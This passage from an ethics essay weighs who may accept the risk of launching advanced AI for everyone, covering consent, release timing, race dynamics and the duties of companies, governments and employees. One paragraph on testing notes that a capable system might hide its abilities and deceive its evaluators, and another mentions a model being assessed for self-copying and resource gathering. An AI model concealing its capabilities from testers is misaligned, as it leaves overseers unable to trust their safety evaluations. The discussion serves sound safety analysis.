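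Lazar identifies a similar problem with any rule that lets people ignore probabilities below some threshold. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 percent. She could divide "the wind changes" into a hundred more specific possibilities, each with its own wind speed and direction, and ignore them all. A company with a similar rule could divide one dangerous launch into a series of small updates. Lazar thinks moral philosophy needs a theory of how to act well over a sequence of choices, because the risks of a sequence can look quite different from the risks of its parts. For AI, this suggests a limit on the risk that all developers together may impose, and no developer can enforce that limit alone.

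### Who may accept the gamble for everyone?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because not building superintelligence isn't safe either. A patient who refuses surgery may die within months, whereas someone who refuses to play roulette can expect to go on living.

The comparison with surgery is a good reply to anyone who looks only at the danger from AI, but it also makes consent matter, and the models leave consent out. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would triple her life expectancy. Even people who play Russian roulette normally choose to play. A developer who releases a dangerous system without asking anyone is more like a surgeon who operates on every patient in a ward without their consent, including those who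 had decided to wait.

The safest release date also differs from person to person. In the invented company's case, releasing now exposes each person to a 2 percent risk of death. If the company waits a year, each person faces their own chance of dying during that year, plus a risk of about 1.5 percent from the release. Waiting is therefore safer for anyone whose chance of dying during the year is below about 0.5 percent. In rich countries, a person's yearly chance of dying usually rises above that level in their fifties, and the world's median age is in the early thirties.

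Most people would be safer if the company waited, even though releasing now saves 20 million more lives in expectation. This is because deaths are concentrated among people who are old or ill. A vote based purely on self-interest would probably favour waiting, and many of those who lost would die before the launch.

The very old and the very sick have a serious complaint too. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait, and so postpone the launch indefinitely. A fair procedure would have to hear people who may die before a delayed launch. But they would be asking everyone else to accept a danger for their sake, which is usually harder to justify than refusing to help them.

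Individual consent can't settle the question. Häggström discusses the problem using Sven Ove Hansson's work on informed consent outside medicine. If each person has a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the launch, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that has made people richer. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to call the procedure informed consent.

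Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks no such consent existed in 2025. This standard is more realistic, but a national election can't fully meet it. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so even a well-informed American majority would be accepting the risk mostly on behalf of foreigners. Children can't vote either. Parents may consent to a risky operation for a child who needs it, but they must act in the child's interests. A healthy child has the most to gain from a safer launch later.

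Someone who must decide for others without their consent could try to follow those people's attitudes to risk. In one of Lazar's examples, a villain will kill both Alf and Betty unless you flip a coin or roll a die. If you flip the coin, he kills both on heads and neither on tails. If you roll the die, he kills Alf on an even number and Betty on an odd one. On average, one person dies either way, but a cautious person will roll the die, because it rules out the worst result, in which both die.

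An immediate launch is more like the coin, since it may kill everyone at once. Waiting is more like the die, because many people will certainly die during the year, but nearly everyone else will survive. Lara Buchak argues that we should defer to the most cautious of the people affected, as long as their caution is reasonable. Lazar is unsure about Buchak's view but thinks we should be more cautious when the worst outcome is very bad. Either view would give the company another reason to wait, although the later launch still carries a 1.5 percent risk of the worst outcome.

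Fairness also depends on who gets the benefits. Bostrom mentions that the people who carry out a successful launch may gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country may benefit more than others. Surgeons also make money from operations, but the patient gets the repaired heart. A developer would have a better answer to the farmer if it could guarantee her the same medicine its shareholders would get. Lazar holds that even a permissible act can wrong people and so call for an apology or reparation, but if the launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to give or receive either.

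### A company, a government and an employee

The company developing an AI system controls it, so it has the most direct duty. Häggström argues that the burden of proof falls on developers, not their critics, and that developers have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Lazar suggests that the relevant probabilities are the ones you would have after doing an appropriate amount of research, though he admits that it is hard to say how much is appropriate. On this view, a company that skips its safety tests can't defend itself by saying that it had no evidence of danger.

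Developers have gone ahead with doubts before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research. Neither catastrophe happened, but that doesn't show that the people in charge had been careful enough, just as arriving home safely doesn't show that a drunk driver was fit to drive.

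Testing may not be enough to fulfil the duty. No set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. A capable system might also hide its abilities, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that it isn't deceiving them. And staff have to use the system to test it before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is a problem if it is good at manipulating people. A test that exposes even some dangerous systems reduces the risk, so Häggström goes too far in concluding that this kind of testing is, strictly speaking, useless. But passing such tests is weak evidence that a very capable system is safe, and a company that relies on them alone hasn't met Häggström's burden of proof.

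A government that allows the release does more than fail to help, even though it doesn't build the system, because protecting people from one another is one of a government's main jobs. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't push him in. The government can also do things that no company can, such as hold a vote on the risk and make all the developers in the country follow the same rules. Bostrom considers letting companies deploy advanced systems only if the systems meet safety standards. He thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but that it would be difficult to write sensible standards precisely enough.

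An employee has much less control. If an engineer resigns, the company will probably replace her, and she may have a family to support. Lazar's rule about unreasonable sacrifices protects her more than it protects her employer when the question is whether to do extra good, such as spending her weekends on safety research. That protection is weaker if her own act exposes people to the danger. The rule therefore protects someone who knowingly signs a false safety report less than someone who runs the company's payroll, even if both would lose their jobs by refusing. At a minimum, the engineer shouldn't hide what she knows from the people who decide whether to launch.

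### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers can't easily claim they were unaware of the danger. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and both he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Häggström suggests several reasons why they continue. They may believe that someone else will build advanced AI anyway, and he quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Each company may also believe that humanity will be better off if it gets there first. They may be confident that they can solve the safety problems in time, or be responding to ordinary commercial incentives.

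He adds that an explanation isn't necessarily an excuse. Whether having rivals is an excuse depends partly on what those rivals would do. Suppose the invented company's system has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and a rival's has a 4 percent chance.

| What the rival does | Total risk if the company stays out | Total risk if the company releases |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases | 0% | 2% |
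| Releases only if the company stays out | 4% | 2% |
| Releases either way | 4% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the company halves the danger by releasing its system, so expected value supports the release. In the third, releasing the system makes things worse unless it can protect people from the rival's. Whether humanity needs a careful company to win the race therefore depends on whether winning would stop the other companies. The history Häggström describes isn't encouraging. DeepMind's founders set it up to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI came about partly from distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI came about from distrust of OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, and none of the earlier ones left the race.

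The second row resembles the controlled burns firefighters set to remove fuel before the fire season. Lazar notes that many of Australia's fiercest bushfires began as controlled burns, but a burn can be justified if the weather forecast is good. The fire service also has public authority to take the risk. A private landowner who burned a forest near a town because he expected his neighbour to burn it less carefully would need very good evidence about the neighbour, and would still have to explain why he didn't call the fire service.

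The case is harder for critics if the rival's system is exactly as dangerous and only one of the two companies will release its system. The total risk is then 2 percent whatever the company does, so the difference in expected value disappears. According to Unruh's answer to the Paralysis Argument, the constraint against doing harm has no extra force when an act doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk. If the rival's plans count as part of the background, the company doesn't increase anyone's risk, and the people it endangers seem to lose their special complaint.

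That can't be right in general, because it would also excuse an arms dealer whose competitor would have sold the dictator the same weapons. The obvious fix is to leave other people's wrongdoing out of the baseline when we ask whether an act increases risk. Ruth could still drive to the shops, since the distant accidents that follow don't depend on a rival planning the same wrong. But neither the company nor its rival could use the other's plans to dismiss the complaint against its own. Otherwise, two companies could expose everyone to a 2 percent risk without either being accountable for it.

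A company has a better defence if it would stop as soon as its rivals did and is trying to get them to stop. It is then like a country that keeps its weapons while negotiating a treaty to abolish them. If it refuses a workable agreement to stop, or lobbies against one, it can no longer blame its rivals for its decision to continue.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their systems before release. Rivals can therefore adopt the same precautions together, which weakens the excuse that a company would fall behind if it were careful alone. But a commitment to test doesn't require a company to delay a system it finds dangerous, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment.

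Häggström thinks strict regulation will probably be necessary, first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and soon afterwards through binding international agreements. A binding American law would prevent American developers from using one another as an excuse, though they could still point to developers in China. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is probably true, but two governments can each want to avoid a catastrophe and still race towards one if neither trusts the other to stop.
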